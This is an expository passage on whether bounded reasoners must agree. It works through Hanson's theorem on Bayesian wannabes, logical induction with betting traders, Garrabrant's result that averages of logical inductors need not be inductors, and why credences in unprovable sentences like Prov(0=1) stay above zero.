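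The theorem also requires that the same information lead both agents to the same result. Suppose neither Ann nor Bob has heard about the lemma, but her computer is twice as fast as his. Within the hour, her copy of the program finishes both lines of attack and prints 0.9, and his again prints 0.5. They have the same axioms, program and information about S, and their credences differ only because her program has done more computation.

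## Can a disagreement rest on differences in computation alone?

Ann's credence of 0.9 and Bob's of 0.5 differ only because her computer is faster. Robin Hanson calls reasoners like them *Bayesian wannabes*. They want to be Bayesians, who start from a prior and condition it correctly on whatever they learn, but they lack the computing power and make errors.

Two people's estimates can differ because of their priors, their information or their errors. Different priors alone are enough for them to agree to disagree, and different errors alone seem to be enough too, but by Aumann's theorem different information alone is not. Information and errors together might still produce an agreement to disagree that could not come from errors alone. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, argues that this cannot happen if the two people share a prior and agree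 that they satisfy some simple constraints. Under those conditions, if they agree to disagree about anything, they also agree to disagree about a quantity on which information about the world has no bearing.

Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics* (1998), gives an early version of the theorem and an example of a disagreement that comes from errors alone. Two people estimate the value of a gold coin. They agree that it has a radius of 10 units and a height of 0.1, and that gold is worth $100 per unit of volume. One takes π to be 3.14 and gets $3,140, while the other takes it to be 22/7 and gets about $3,143. They have shared all their information about the coin, and each knows which approximation the other uses, but neither is willing to calculate π more exactly.

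### Errors and average errors

Hanson keeps Aumann's finite set of states, common prior and information partitions. The agents estimate a *variable* X, which has a definite value in each state. If the dispute is about an event, X is 1 in the states where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, so an estimate of X is a credence in the event.

An agent's *ideal estimate* is the average of X over her cell, weighted by the prior. Her *error* is the estimate she actually makes minus the ideal one. Errors can be any size and can differ between cells, but they are constant within a cell because an ideal agent in her position could work out what number she would arrive at. Her *average error* over a set of states is the average of her errors there, weighted by the prior.

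Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Ann sees the first, Bob sees the second, and X is 1 if both land heads. The ideal credence for either of them is 1/2 after seeing heads and 0 after seeing tails. Assume this is too hard for them to work out, and that Ann always says 0.4 and Bob always says 0.1. Ann's error, her credence minus the ideal one, is then −0.1 if her coin lands heads and +0.4 if it lands tails, for an average of +0.15. Bob's errors are −0.4 and +0.1, for an average of −0.15.

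Ann's error on any occasion depends on how her coin fell. Her average error is 0.15 however the coins fell, so seeing the coins would not help Bob estimate it. Hanson calls a variable *state-independent* if it has the same value in every state. The average error over a fixed set of states is always state-independent, as is the value of π.

### What the agents have to accept

The first constraint, which Hanson calls *self-respect*, is that an agent estimates her own average error to be zero. His reason is that an agent who wants to be accurate should correct any bias she can see in herself. Suppose Ann wants to minimise the expected square of the distance between her estimate and X, and that she can add one fixed correction to all her estimates over some set of states. If e is her error, the squared distance is

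(estimate − X)² = e² + (ideal estimate − X)² + 2e × (ideal estimate − X).

The correction cannot change the middle term, and the last term averages to zero over each cell because e is constant there and the ideal estimate is the average of X. So the best correction is the one that minimizes the average of e², which it does by bringing Ann's average error to zero. In the coin example, it would lower her estimate from 0.4 to 0.25, the prior probability of two heads. If she thought her estimates were 0.15 too high on average, she would expect to do better by subtracting 0.15.

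The second constraint is that the agent is *savvy*, meaning that her estimates of the two average errors satisfy an inequality that the proof establishes between those errors. She does not have to calculate either average error, which might require summing over an enormous number of states.

### The proof

The argument is easier to follow if the agents satisfy these conditions exactly, though Hanson's proof allows for agents who only nearly satisfy them. Let M be the smallest event that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob, as in Aumann's proof. Suppose that throughout M, Ann's estimate of X is at least d higher than Bob's.

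Aumann's addition over cells applies to the ideal estimates, so Ann's and Bob's ideal estimates have the same average over M as X does. We call this average m.

Each actual estimate is the ideal one plus an error. Write e(Ann) and e(Bob) for their average errors over M. Ann's actual estimates then average m + e(Ann), and Bob's average m + e(Bob). Subtracting removes m, and since Ann's estimate is always higher by at least d,

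e(Ann) − e(Bob) ≥ d.

With the two coins, both sides of the inequality are 0.3. A savvy agent respects this inequality. It holds whatever Ann and Bob think of themselves, so at least one of them must have a nonzero average error.

Suppose Bob is savvy and self-respecting. He estimates e(Bob) to be zero, so he must estimate e(Ann) to be at least d. Ann is self-respecting too, so she estimates e(Ann) to be zero. So they disagree about Ann's average error by at least as much as they disagree about X.

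If it is common knowledge that they satisfy the constraints, all this is true in every state in M, so they *agree* to disagree about e(Ann). Ann's estimate of e(Ann) is zero throughout M, so Bob cannot infer anything from it about what she has seen. This is presumably why Hanson says the disagreement about average error holds "in a stronger sense" than the original one.

The approximate version replaces common knowledge with high estimates of probability. Suppose that when either agent thinks that they are in a known disagreement, they really are in one with probability at least p. In the remaining cases their estimates could be anything. If R is the distance between the lowest and highest possible values of X, Bob must put Ann's average error at

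p × d − 2(1 − p) × R

or more. R is 1 for credences. If Ann is at 0.9, Bob is at 0.2 and p is 0.99, Bob must therefore think that Ann is at least 0.673 too high on average. The theorem is much weaker for small disagreements. If their credences differ by only 0.05, it has no consequences unless p is above about 0.976.

### A dispute about one long computation

Hanson does not apply the theorem to provability. But his states are self-consistent descriptions of the world, so "S has a proof in T" is either true in all of them or false in all of them. The disputed variable is therefore already state-independent.

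Suppose a program runs for a billion billion steps and then prints 1 or 0, and let S be the sentence "the program prints 1". PA proves S if the program prints 1 and refutes it otherwise. Ann and Bob cannot run the program to the end. Ann runs a simplified version that skips most of the steps, sees it print 1, and gives S a probability of 0.9. Bob runs the original program on smaller inputs, finds that it prints 1 a fifth of the time, and gives S a probability of 0.2. Each has read the other's code and repeated the other's calculation, so they have the same information.

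An ideal agent would know what the program prints. If X is 1 when it prints 1 and 0 when it prints 0, Ann's error is 0.9 − X in every state, so her average error is also 0.9 − X. Ann estimates this average as 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and Bob estimates it as 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. They satisfy Hanson's constraints, and they agree to disagree about Ann's average error by exactly as much as they disagree about S. But estimating how far 0.9 is from the truth is the same as estimating what the program prints. The theorem reduces other disagreements to disagreements like this one but does not rule this one out.

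Hanson suspects that people in this position are missing a gain they could get by adopting an intermediate estimate and making a payment between them, but he leaves open whether this can be made precise. If Ann and Bob both moved to 0.55, the sum of their squared errors would fall by 0.245 whatever the program printed. But each expects the move to increase their own squared error by about 0.12 and reduce the other's. So agents who care only about their own accuracy have no obvious reason to adopt the intermediate estimate.

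This dispute is temporary, because a finite run of the program would end it. Hanson says average error can in principle be computed without private information. That is true here, but not for every S. If S has no proof, Ann's average error is 0.9, and she and Bob may never find this out.

The theorem applies less trivially if some of the states are impossible worlds, because "S has a proof" can then vary from state to state. An ideal estimate then conditions correctly on the enlarged set of states. In the earlier example of the two tests, Ann's test passes, Bob's fails, and the right credence for both, once they know this, is about 0.43. Suppose Ann slips in her arithmetic and gets 0.5, while Bob gets 0.4. If they are savvy and self-respecting, they must also disagree about how far Ann's estimate is from the figure that the table gives, and they can settle that by doing one division carefully.

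A larger table would take longer to calculate, but the average error would still be a finite sum. If all the numbers in the model are fractions, and the model specifies how the agents form their estimates, PA can prove what that sum is. So when savvy wannabes agree to disagree about the weather, they also agree to disagree about a calculation whose result PA can prove.

### The case against ordinary disagreement

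In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson use the theorem to criticise how people disagree in everyday life. They call a disagreement honest if the disputants respect each other's relevant abilities and take each other's stated opinions to be sincere best estimates. In their example, John and Mary both see a car speeding away. John says it is six years old, and Mary then says three. In real life, Mary could usually predict that John's next estimate would still be above three.

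Ideal agents with a common prior could not be in this position. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that no such agent can publicly predict whether another agent's later estimate will be higher or lower than its own current one. The proof again averages over M. Mary's estimate, John's later estimate and Mary's forecast of John's later estimate all have the same average over M, so her forecast cannot be publicly higher than her own estimate.

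Cowen and Hanson use the theorem about wannabes to answer the possible objection that John and Mary are not ideal agents and are bound to make errors. On their reading, wannabes who do some easy calculations and never agree to disagree about state-independent variables cannot agree to disagree about facts of any kind. Cowen and Hanson add that a person's opinion depends on her recent thoughts and style of analysis as well as on her evidence. If John does not know which way of thinking is most reliable, he should want to average over many of them, so he should give weight to Mary's opinion even if she has no evidence that he lacks.

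Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements persist because people have priors that favour themselves. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Since people disapprove of such priors in others, Cowen and Hanson consider typical disagreements dishonest, usually through self-deception.

Much of this does not carry over to provability. If the state-independent variable is whether S has a proof, the condition that the agents would not agree to disagree about it assumes what is in dispute. Cowen and Hanson also say that the basic argument covers any claim for which the disputants can imagine self-consistent worlds where each side is right. Ann and Bob can't do that for S unless they use impossible worlds, which Cowen and Hanson also allow. The argument for averaging over ways of thinking carries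 over better, because it is about methods and doesn't require different evidence. But it assumes that Ann has no view about whose method is more reliable, and she has one in the dispute about the long computation.

### Whether real agents would accept the constraints

Self-respect is a stronger condition than good calibration. Ann must think her errors average zero over M, the states in which she and Bob are known to disagree. A weather forecaster's 70% forecasts might come true 70% of the time overall but much less often on days when a colleague publicly contradicts her. To satisfy self-respect, she would have to believe she had corrected for those days in particular. Hanson thinks an agent could feasibly make this kind of correction. That seems reasonable for two forecasters who disagree every week and keep records, but less so for two mathematicians in a single dispute about S.

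Hanson also concedes that a limited agent has only an estimate of her expected squared error, and might not choose the correction that minimises even that estimate. He therefore assumes self-respect rather than deriving it. He weakens the assumption by letting agents think they are slightly biased. If Ann and Bob each put their own average error within 0.05 of zero, a known disagreement of 0.7 about S still implies a disagreement of at least 0.6 about Ann's average error. He accepts that the theorem does not apply to agents who are not savvy, or who doubt that the other is. In his view, this doubt is the only kind of difference in information that can by itself explain an agreement to disagree.

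A more basic objection is that agents might satisfy the constraints without having common knowledge that they do. Lederman, who cites Cowen and Hanson, objects that the usual case for common priors shows only that rational agents update on the common prior, not that they know which prior it is, let alone have common knowledge of it. Hanson's argument has the same gap. His reasoning about squared error gives Ann a motive to correct her own bias, but it doesn't assure Bob that she has done so. Uncertainty about the prior also affects average error directly, because the prior supplies the weights. If the prior differs from state to state, Ann's average error may no longer be state-independent.

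Cowen and Hanson reply to the general objection that people are too irrational for such theorems to apply to them. They compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive, who treats the employees' reports as data and tries to correct for their biases. If John and Mary were mutually aware that each had such a "rational core", they should not disagree about the car. The rest of their minds could be very irrational, but the argument still requires mutual awareness, so it does not answer Lederman. The executive also has to work out how much to correct each report, and two executives with the same reports may work this out differently.

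## Do two good reasoners with the same axioms come to agree about what is provable?

Hanson's wannabes can make errors of any size and go on making them for ever. Ann and Bob might do better if both start from the axioms of T and correct their mistakes as the proofs come in. Whether their credences end up the same depends on what counts as correcting mistakes well, by a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a standard, based on betting. Two reasoners who meet it must eventually agree about a great deal, often long before any proof is available, but they can also disagree about a new sentence every day for ever.

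### Credences as prices

An old argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. A limited reasoner can't be expected to avoid all such bets, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that she doesn't can win money from her. Garrabrant and colleagues allow their reasoner to lose some money, but require that nobody with modest computing power can win unlimited amounts from her at limited risk.

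Suppose Ann publishes a price each day for every sentence in the language of T. If her price for S is 0.7, she will buy or sell shares in S at 70 cents, and each share is worth $1 if S is true and nothing if it is false. Her price is her credence in S. Some program must be able to compute all her prices.

A *deductive process* is a program that lists theorems of T, adding finitely many sentences each day and never removing any. In the standard example, where T is PA, the list on day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, and Ann's task is to predict which sentences will.

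The bets against her come from *traders*, which are programs that produce a set of orders for each day. A trader's running time on day n must be polynomial in n, which means at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. The orders can depend on Ann's prices up to and including that day, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the orders.

Many of a trader's shares will not pay anything for a very long time, if ever, so we need another way to value them. We consider every way of assigning true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems on the list true. Each assignment gives the shares a definite value, and subtracting their cost gives a possible net worth. A trader *exploits* Ann if its possible net worths, over all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Ann is a *logical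 inductor* over T if no polynomial-time trader exploits her.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a trader who buys one share of "1+1=2" every day at a price that stays at 50 cents for ever. Suppose the theorem reaches the list on day 10. By day 9, the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares. The list has not yet ruled out that the sentence is false, so the trader's lowest possible net worth is −$4.50. From day 10 on, every share is certain to be worth $1. The trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000, and the gains never stop. So Ann is not a logical inductor if she prices "1+1=2" this way. This trader could not exploit her if her price rose towards $1 fast enough to keep the trader's total gain finite.

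Traders can also profit from sentences that T neither proves nor disproves. If Ann sells shares in such a sentence S at 20 cents and shares in not-S at 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any assignment, so the twenty shares are always worth $10 together, even though no proof will show which ten are valuable.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard for any deductive process. It goes through all the polynomial-time traders, caps what each can lose, and combines their orders into those of one large trader, giving later traders less weight. Each day, it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences are true. The possible gain on day n is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the total stays below $1. If any of the original traders could exploit these prices, the large trader could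 too, so none of them can.

Such prices exist because the orders are continuous. If a trader's orders change smoothly from buying to selling as the price of S rises, there is a price in between at which the trader does neither. There would be no such price if the trader instead bought S at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price.

### Agreement about single sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their theorems about one inductor at a time. But the theorems hold for every logical inductor over T, so we can apply them to Ann and Bob separately and compare the results.

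An inductor's price for any given sentence converges to a limit. If Ann's price for S kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying a share at 40 cents and selling it at 60 forever, making 20 cents each time whether or not S was true.

If T proves S, the limit is 1. If it were lower, a trader could wait for S to reach the list and then buy a share every day, as with "1+1=2". If T refutes S, the limit is 0, by the same argument with selling in place of buying. So Ann and Bob cannot have a lasting disagreement about a sentence that T settles. They can see the proofs in different orders, as long as each eventually sees them all.

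If S has a proof, both credences in Prov(S) go to 1. But if T refutes S, it does not refute Prov(S), because it would have to prove that some sentence has no proof and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. An inductor's price for Prov(S) therefore stays above 0. For a sentence that T settles, the price of S is a better measure of how strongly an inductor expects a proof, since a share in S ends up worth $1 if T proves S and nothing if T refutes it.

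Agreement in the limit is easy to reach. Two people who each gave every sentence credence 0 until they found a proof of it, and credence 1 afterwards, would both eventually be certain of every theorem. Logical inductors agree earlier because they anticipate theorems before finding proofs.

### Agreement before the proofs arrive

Suppose that for every number n, a program runs on input n for an extremely long time and then prints 0, 1 or 2, but T cannot prove this general claim. Let Sₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". T proves each Sₙ, because running the program on input n to the end amounts to a proof of Sₙ. That proof may be far too long to reach the list by day n, but writing down Sₙ takes almost no time because it requires only the text of the program and the number n.

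A theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction* covers such cases. If every sentence in a sequence is a theorem of T, and a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, then an inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

To see why, suppose Ann's price for Sₙ on day n is below 99 cents for infinitely many n. A trader can buy one share on such a day and wait until the proof reaches the list before buying another. The trader never has more than $1 at risk and makes at least a cent each time. This exploits Ann however long the waits are, because exploitation has no deadline. So if Ann and Bob are both inductors, their prices for Sₙ on day n are both at least 99 cents for all but finitely many n, and therefore within a cent of each other. By a companion theorem, the prices also stay close to $1 on all later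 days.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas faster than he or anyone else could prove them. Hardy, who insisted on proof, could check some of them, find them correct, and begin to trust the next ones. Two people in Hardy's position who started with quite different opinions of Ramanujan would both end up trusting him if he were always right.

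The theorem also implies that Ann and Bob come to agree about the absence of short proofs. Suppose S has no proof in T, and let f be any computable function. For each n, a finite search confirms that S has no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer, so T proves this. Ann and Bob therefore both become almost certain of it by day n, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. This holds in particular when S is 0=1. Any remaining difference between their credences in Prov(S) concerns proofs too long for any such bound to cover.

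Inductors also learn how sentences constrain each other. In the example of the program, exactly one of the sentences "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" is true for each n, so an inductor's prices for them on day n must add up to nearly 1. This theorem constrains only the sum, so it allows Ann's prices to be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 while Bob's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Agreement about frequencies

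Sometimes no quick method can identify the true sentences in a sequence. Let Sₙ now be the claim that the Ack(n, n)-th decimal digit of π is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full. T settles each of these claims, but if there is no quick way to predict the answers, the sensible credence is about 10%.

Suppose someone tries to pick out a part of the sequence in which 7s are unusually common or rare. Her rule must run in polynomial time and pick infinitely many sentences, and when deciding whether to pick Sₙ it may use the inductor's prices up to day n. (Like a trader's orders, the rule must vary continuously with the prices, so it may pick a sentence to a fractional degree.) The sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency p, relative to that inductor, if the proportion of true sentences among her picks tends to p under every such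 rule. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for Sₙ on day n then also tends to p. Roughly speaking, if the price were often well above p, a trader could sell shares on just those days and profit on average.

If the digits of π are pseudorandom relative to Ann's prices and relative to Bob's, then both sets of prices end up near 10%. The prices can't settle at different frequencies, because "pick every sentence" is a permitted rule for both Ann and Bob, so the frequency p must be the proportion of true sentences in the whole sequence.

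Suppose instead that the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that all the sentences in a cluster make the same claim, that a particular late digit of π is even. The overall proportion of true sentences never converges, because each new cluster is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the sequence is not pseudorandom by the definition above. A stronger version of the theorem covers it by considering only rules that, roughly speaking, pick each sentence only after the answer to the previous one is known. If the digits are unpredictable in this sense, Ann and Bob both give each sentence a credence of about 1/2. This is reasonable even for a cluster of a billion sentences that all turn out to be true, because neither could have known in advance whether the digit would be even.

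Whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends on whose probabilities the rule may use. If Ann were good at predicting the digits, the rule "pick the sentences to which Ann gives more than 50%" would pick mostly true ones. The sequence could still look random to anyone who had only Bob's probabilities, and Bob could stay at 10% while Ann did much better. So this theorem allows inductors to disagree about sequences that look random to only one of them.

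### How long agreement takes

None of these theorems gives a date by which Ann and Bob will agree. Provability induction guarantees that after some day, an inductor always prices the nth theorem above 99 cents on day n, but Garrabrant and colleagues put no limit on how late that day can be. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues acknowledge "poor convergence bounds" and say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently.

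A better algorithm might learn faster, but the criterion doesn't require speed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. They give the example of ruining all its prices on day 23. We could also ruin its prices on the first billion days, so that Ann prices 1+1=2 at 0 throughout while Bob prices it at 1. A trader could win a great deal of money from Ann in that time, but only a finite amount.

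There is no date by which two inductors must agree about anything, and no disagreement over a finite period can show that either of them is not an inductor. The agreement results are therefore a much weaker guide to actual mathematicians, who have decades at most. None of these theorems implies that two mathematicians who reason well should agree by now.

### The average of two inductors

Even with unlimited time, two inductors can keep disagreeing about new sentences. The evidence comes from a question that Sam Eisenstat asked about compromise. If Ann and Bob are both logical inductors with the same deductive process, and we average their prices, is the result always a logical inductor? Scott Garrabrant showed that it is not, in a post called *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

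Let Bob be any logical inductor over PA. For each n, let Lₙ be the sentence

"Bob's price for Lₙ on day n is below 1/2."

Lₙ can refer to itself because a standard technique of Gödel's produces an arithmetical sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that Bob's price for that sentence on day n is below 1/2. This price is the output of a finite computation, so PA proves Lₙ if the price is below 1/2 and refutes it otherwise.

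If Bob's price for Lₙ is well below 1/2, Lₙ is true and he is selling shares worth a dollar for less than 50 cents. If his price is well above 1/2, Lₙ is false and he is buying worthless shares. A trader could exploit him if his price were off by more than any fixed amount, such as a cent, on infinitely many days, so his price for Lₙ on day n must tend to 1/2. The price gets so close to 1/2 that a polynomial-time trader, whose trades must vary continuously with the price, cannot profit from which side of 1/2 it is on.

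Ann's position is different because the sentence is about Bob's price, not hers. Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute Bob's price for Lₙ on day n. Garrabrant constructs Ann with the usual algorithm, except that she must avoid exploitation by every trader whose running time is polynomial in f(n), rather than in n. These traders include all the ordinary polynomial-time ones, so Ann is also a logical inductor. They also include a trader that computes Bob's price, and so determines whether Lₙ is true, before trading with Ann. To avoid exploitation by that trader, Ann's price for Lₙ on day n must approach 1 when Lₙ is true and 0 when it is false, as n grows.

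Once n is large, the prices on day n are approximately as follows.

| | Lₙ is true | Lₙ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's price | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ann's price | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average price | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Best trade at the average price | buy a share | sell a share |
| Gain per share | $0.25 | $0.25 |

A trader can profit from the average price without computing anything about Bob. It buys one share of Lₙ if the price is near 75 cents, which shows that Lₙ is true, and sells one if the price is near 25 cents, which shows that Lₙ is false. It then waits for the deductive process to settle Lₙ and does the same with a later sentence. The trader may lose money early on, before the prices are close to those in the table, but after that it gains about 25 cents every round. The average is therefore not a logical inductor.

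Garrabrant considers only the equal average, but the argument works for any weights strictly between 0 and 1. If Ann's price has weight w and Bob's has 1 − w, the mixed price is near (1 + w)/2 when Lₙ is true and near (1 − w)/2 when it is false. The trader can therefore tell from the price whether Lₙ is true, and makes about (1 − w)/2 dollars per share.

The average is more accurate than Bob's price, since it is off by only 1/4 each time and his is off by 1/2. Yet a polynomial-time trader can exploit the average but not Bob's price, which contains no usable hint about which way to bet. The criterion concerns whether fast traders can exploit the prices, so one reasoner can satisfy it while knowing much less than another who also satisfies it. This also counts against the intermediate estimate that Hanson suspected disputants might benefit from adopting, because Ann's and Bob's prices each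 meet the criterion and their average does not.

### A new dispute every day

Garrabrant's post is about averages, but the same construction shows that two logical inductors over PA can disagree forever. From some day on, Ann's and Bob's prices for Lₙ on day n differ by nearly 1/2. Each disagreement is temporary, because either Lₙ or its negation eventually appears on the list of theorems, and Bob's price for Lₙ then follows Ann's to 1 or 0. By then, they disagree about many newer sentences.

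The disagreement is also about what is provable. PA settles every Lₙ, so Lₙ is true exactly when PA proves it. The computation of Bob's price gives a computable bound g(n) on the length of the shortest proof of Lₙ, if one exists. PA therefore proves that Lₙ is equivalent to "Lₙ has a proof of at most g(n) symbols". Inductors learn to give nearly the same price to sentences that PA proves equivalent, if a program can write the sentences down quickly. So Ann is almost certain whether such a proof exists, while Bob's credence that one exists is about 1/2.

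Bob's record would not show a bias. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a sequence of sentences like this, the average difference between an inductor's prices and the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one) comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. Bob's prices are near 1/2, so whenever this happens, about half of the sentences up to that point are true. His "50%" accurately describes the sequence as a whole, but Ann's record is better because she can tell the sentences apart.

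However, Ann and Bob have not agreed to disagree in Aumann's sense, because Ann's price is not common knowledge. The sentence "Ann's price for Lₙ on day n is above 1/2 if and only if Lₙ is true" is true for all large n, and a finite computation confirms it each time. By provability induction, Bob becomes almost certain of it by day n. He therefore believes that Ann has the right answer. But since his credence in Lₙ is about 1/2, his credence that her price is above 1/2 must also be about 1/2. He knows that she disagrees with him, and by roughly how much, but not in which direction.

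The proof requires Ann to have much more computing power than Bob, because she has to withstand traders who have time to repeat his calculations. This is a more extreme version of the earlier example of two computers running the same program at different speeds. The proof does not show that inductors of similar strength would also keep disagreeing.

A commenter on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* notes that the two inductors, Ann and Bob, have very different strengths, and asks what would happen if traders betting against either one could also see the other's prices. Alternatively, we could just require that no trader with access to both sets of prices can exploit either inductor. The commenter asks whether averages of such inductors would be logical inductors.

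Garrabrant's pair does not meet this requirement. A trader who could see Ann's price for Lₙ would know whether to buy or sell at Bob's price of about 50 cents, and would make about 50 cents on every share. Bob could not protect himself by copying Ann, because if he raised his price close to 1 to match hers, Lₙ would become false. He has to stay near 1/2 whatever he sees, so he is safe from such traders only if they cannot tell from Ann's prices whether Lₙ is true. Any pair that meets the requirement must therefore be more evenly matched on these sentences than Garrabrant's.

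Another commenter asks whether a weighted average of two inductors' limiting prices is always the limit of some inductor. A reply in the same thread shows that it isn't if the weights can be any real numbers. A program computes each inductor's prices, and there are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many limits, but two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages. The reply suggests that the interesting case is when the weights are rational or at least computable. All the limits are the same for any sentence that T settles, so the question is only about sentences independent of T.

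## Can a disagreement about a single sentence last for ever?

If S has a proof in T, then T also proves Prov(S), so two logical inductors' prices for Prov(S) both go to 100% and any dispute about it ends. If S has no proof, T usually neither proves nor refutes Prov(S). Ann's price can then settle at 20% and Bob's at 80%, even if each can work out what the other thinks.

### What T cannot rule out

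Suppose S has no proof in T. Then not-Prov(S) is true, but T does not prove it. Everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who had a proof of 0=1 could turn it into a proof of S by adding a few lines. T can verify that this recipe always works, so it proves "if Prov(0=1), then Prov(S)", which is equivalent to

if not-Prov(S), then Con(T).

So if T proved not-Prov(S), it would also prove Con(T), which no consistent theory like T can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The argument works for every S, even one that T disproves. For example, PA proves that 1+1 is not 3, but it does not prove that "1+1=3" has no proof in PA. When Kirby and Paris showed that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, they had to rely on the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

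T might also make the opposite mistake and prove Prov(S) when S has no proof. A Sigma-1 sound theory never does this, but some consistent theories do. One example is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, since otherwise PA would prove its own consistency. But it proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in it. Two inductors over this theory have no lasting disagreement about provability, but only because both end up certain of the same falsehoods, such as that the theory proves 0=1.

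If T is Sigma-1 sound, Prov(S) is independent of T whenever S has no proof. Some of these independent sentences are equivalent in T. If T refutes S, it proves that not-S has a proof, so it also proves that a proof of S would make T inconsistent. Prov(S) is then equivalent to Prov(0=1) in T. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so equivalent sentences have the same limiting price. Inductors that disagree in the limit about whether PA proves 1+1=3 therefore also disagree about whether PA is consistent.

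If T neither proves nor refutes S, the limit for Prov(S) is at least as high as the limit for Prov(0=1), and it may be higher. So if Ann's credence that T is inconsistent converges to 0.2, her credence in Prov(S) converges to at least 0.2 for every S.

### Why neither credence reaches 0

An inductor's limiting price for a sentence is above 0 unless T refutes the sentence, and below 1 unless T proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *non-dogmatism* and prove it using a trader with one dollar to spend.

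Suppose Ann's price for Prov(0=1) sank towards 0. The trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but the number of shares it owns grows without limit. Since T never refutes Prov(0=1), there is always some assignment of truth values to sentences, consistent with every theorem listed so far, that makes each share worth $1. The trader's possible net worth therefore has no upper bound and never falls below −$1, so the trader exploits Ann.

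If T is consistent, none of these shares pays out. The trader is rich only in assignments where T proves 0=1, which remain possible only because T cannot rule them out. Someone who gave Prov(S) credence 0 until she found a proof of S would be right about every S in the limit, and two people who followed this rule would never have a lasting disagreement about provability. The criterion still counts her as exploitable because, under it, a share's value depends on what T can rule out rather than on what is true. So whether lasting disagreement is possible depends partly on the choice to value shares this way.

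One reason for the choice is that no evidence can move a Bayesian away from a probability of 0 or 1. Statisticians have therefore long advised against giving those values to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. Dennis Lindley named this advice *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Inductors can break the rule on particular days, but not in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone with non-dogmatic beliefs can easily assume an unproved sentence and work out her new credences. If Ann's credence in the sentence were 0, she would have to divide by 0 to do this.

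### Proofs of no definite length

Let T be PA, and assume that PA is Sigma-1 sound and therefore consistent. Ann and Bob both end up certain that no proof of 0=1 has a billion symbols or fewer, and the same is true for any other length. But neither ends up certain that there is no proof at all. Suppose their limits for Prov(0=1) are 0.2 and 0.8. Their limits for some related sentences are then as follows.

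| Sentence | Ann's limit | Bob's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1+1=3 | 0 | 0 |
| "1+1=3" has a proof in PA of at most a billion symbols | 0 | 0 |
| "1+1=3" has a proof in PA | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| PA is consistent | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Bob is certain that 1+1 is not 3, but he gives 80% to the claim that PA proves 1+1=3, without expecting a proof of any particular length. Non-dogmatism forces every inductor over PA to hold some credence in this way, so it is less peculiar than it first seemed.

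It makes sense because of *non-standard numbers*. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures with extra elements, each greater than every ordinary number. Since PA does not refute Prov(0=1), some such structure contains an element that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0=1". This element is not an ordinary number, so nobody could decode it into a finite list of formulas. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the list of theorems never provides evidence against such numbers, so an inductor never rules them out. An answer in a LessWrong thread, *Updating on the observations "ϕ(n) for all 0≤n≤N", the probability of ∀nϕ(n)*, applies this to general claims about numbers. Even if a property holds of every ordinary number, it might fail for a non-standard one, so an inductor's credence that it holds of all numbers can stay below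 1.

This raises a doubt about what Ann and Bob are disagreeing over. Prov(S) is true exactly when S has a proof, provided its variables range over the ordinary numbers. But the inductors have only the theorems of T to go by, and no list of axioms like PA's can exclude the non-standard numbers. Their prices therefore reflect every reading of Prov(S) that T allows, including readings on which a "proof" need not be finite. Someone who is sure that she means only finite proofs might say that Bob's 80% is not a credence about proofs.

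By contrast, Ann and Bob come to agree that PA has no proof of 0=1 within any computable bound on length. An inductor over PA also comes to trust the usual axioms of set theory in this way, if they are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these results are unimpressive on their own, because a reasoner who assumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would do just as well. But that reasoner would keep trusting many inconsistent theories for a very long time. If a program can quickly write down one inconsistent theory after another, an inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day n.

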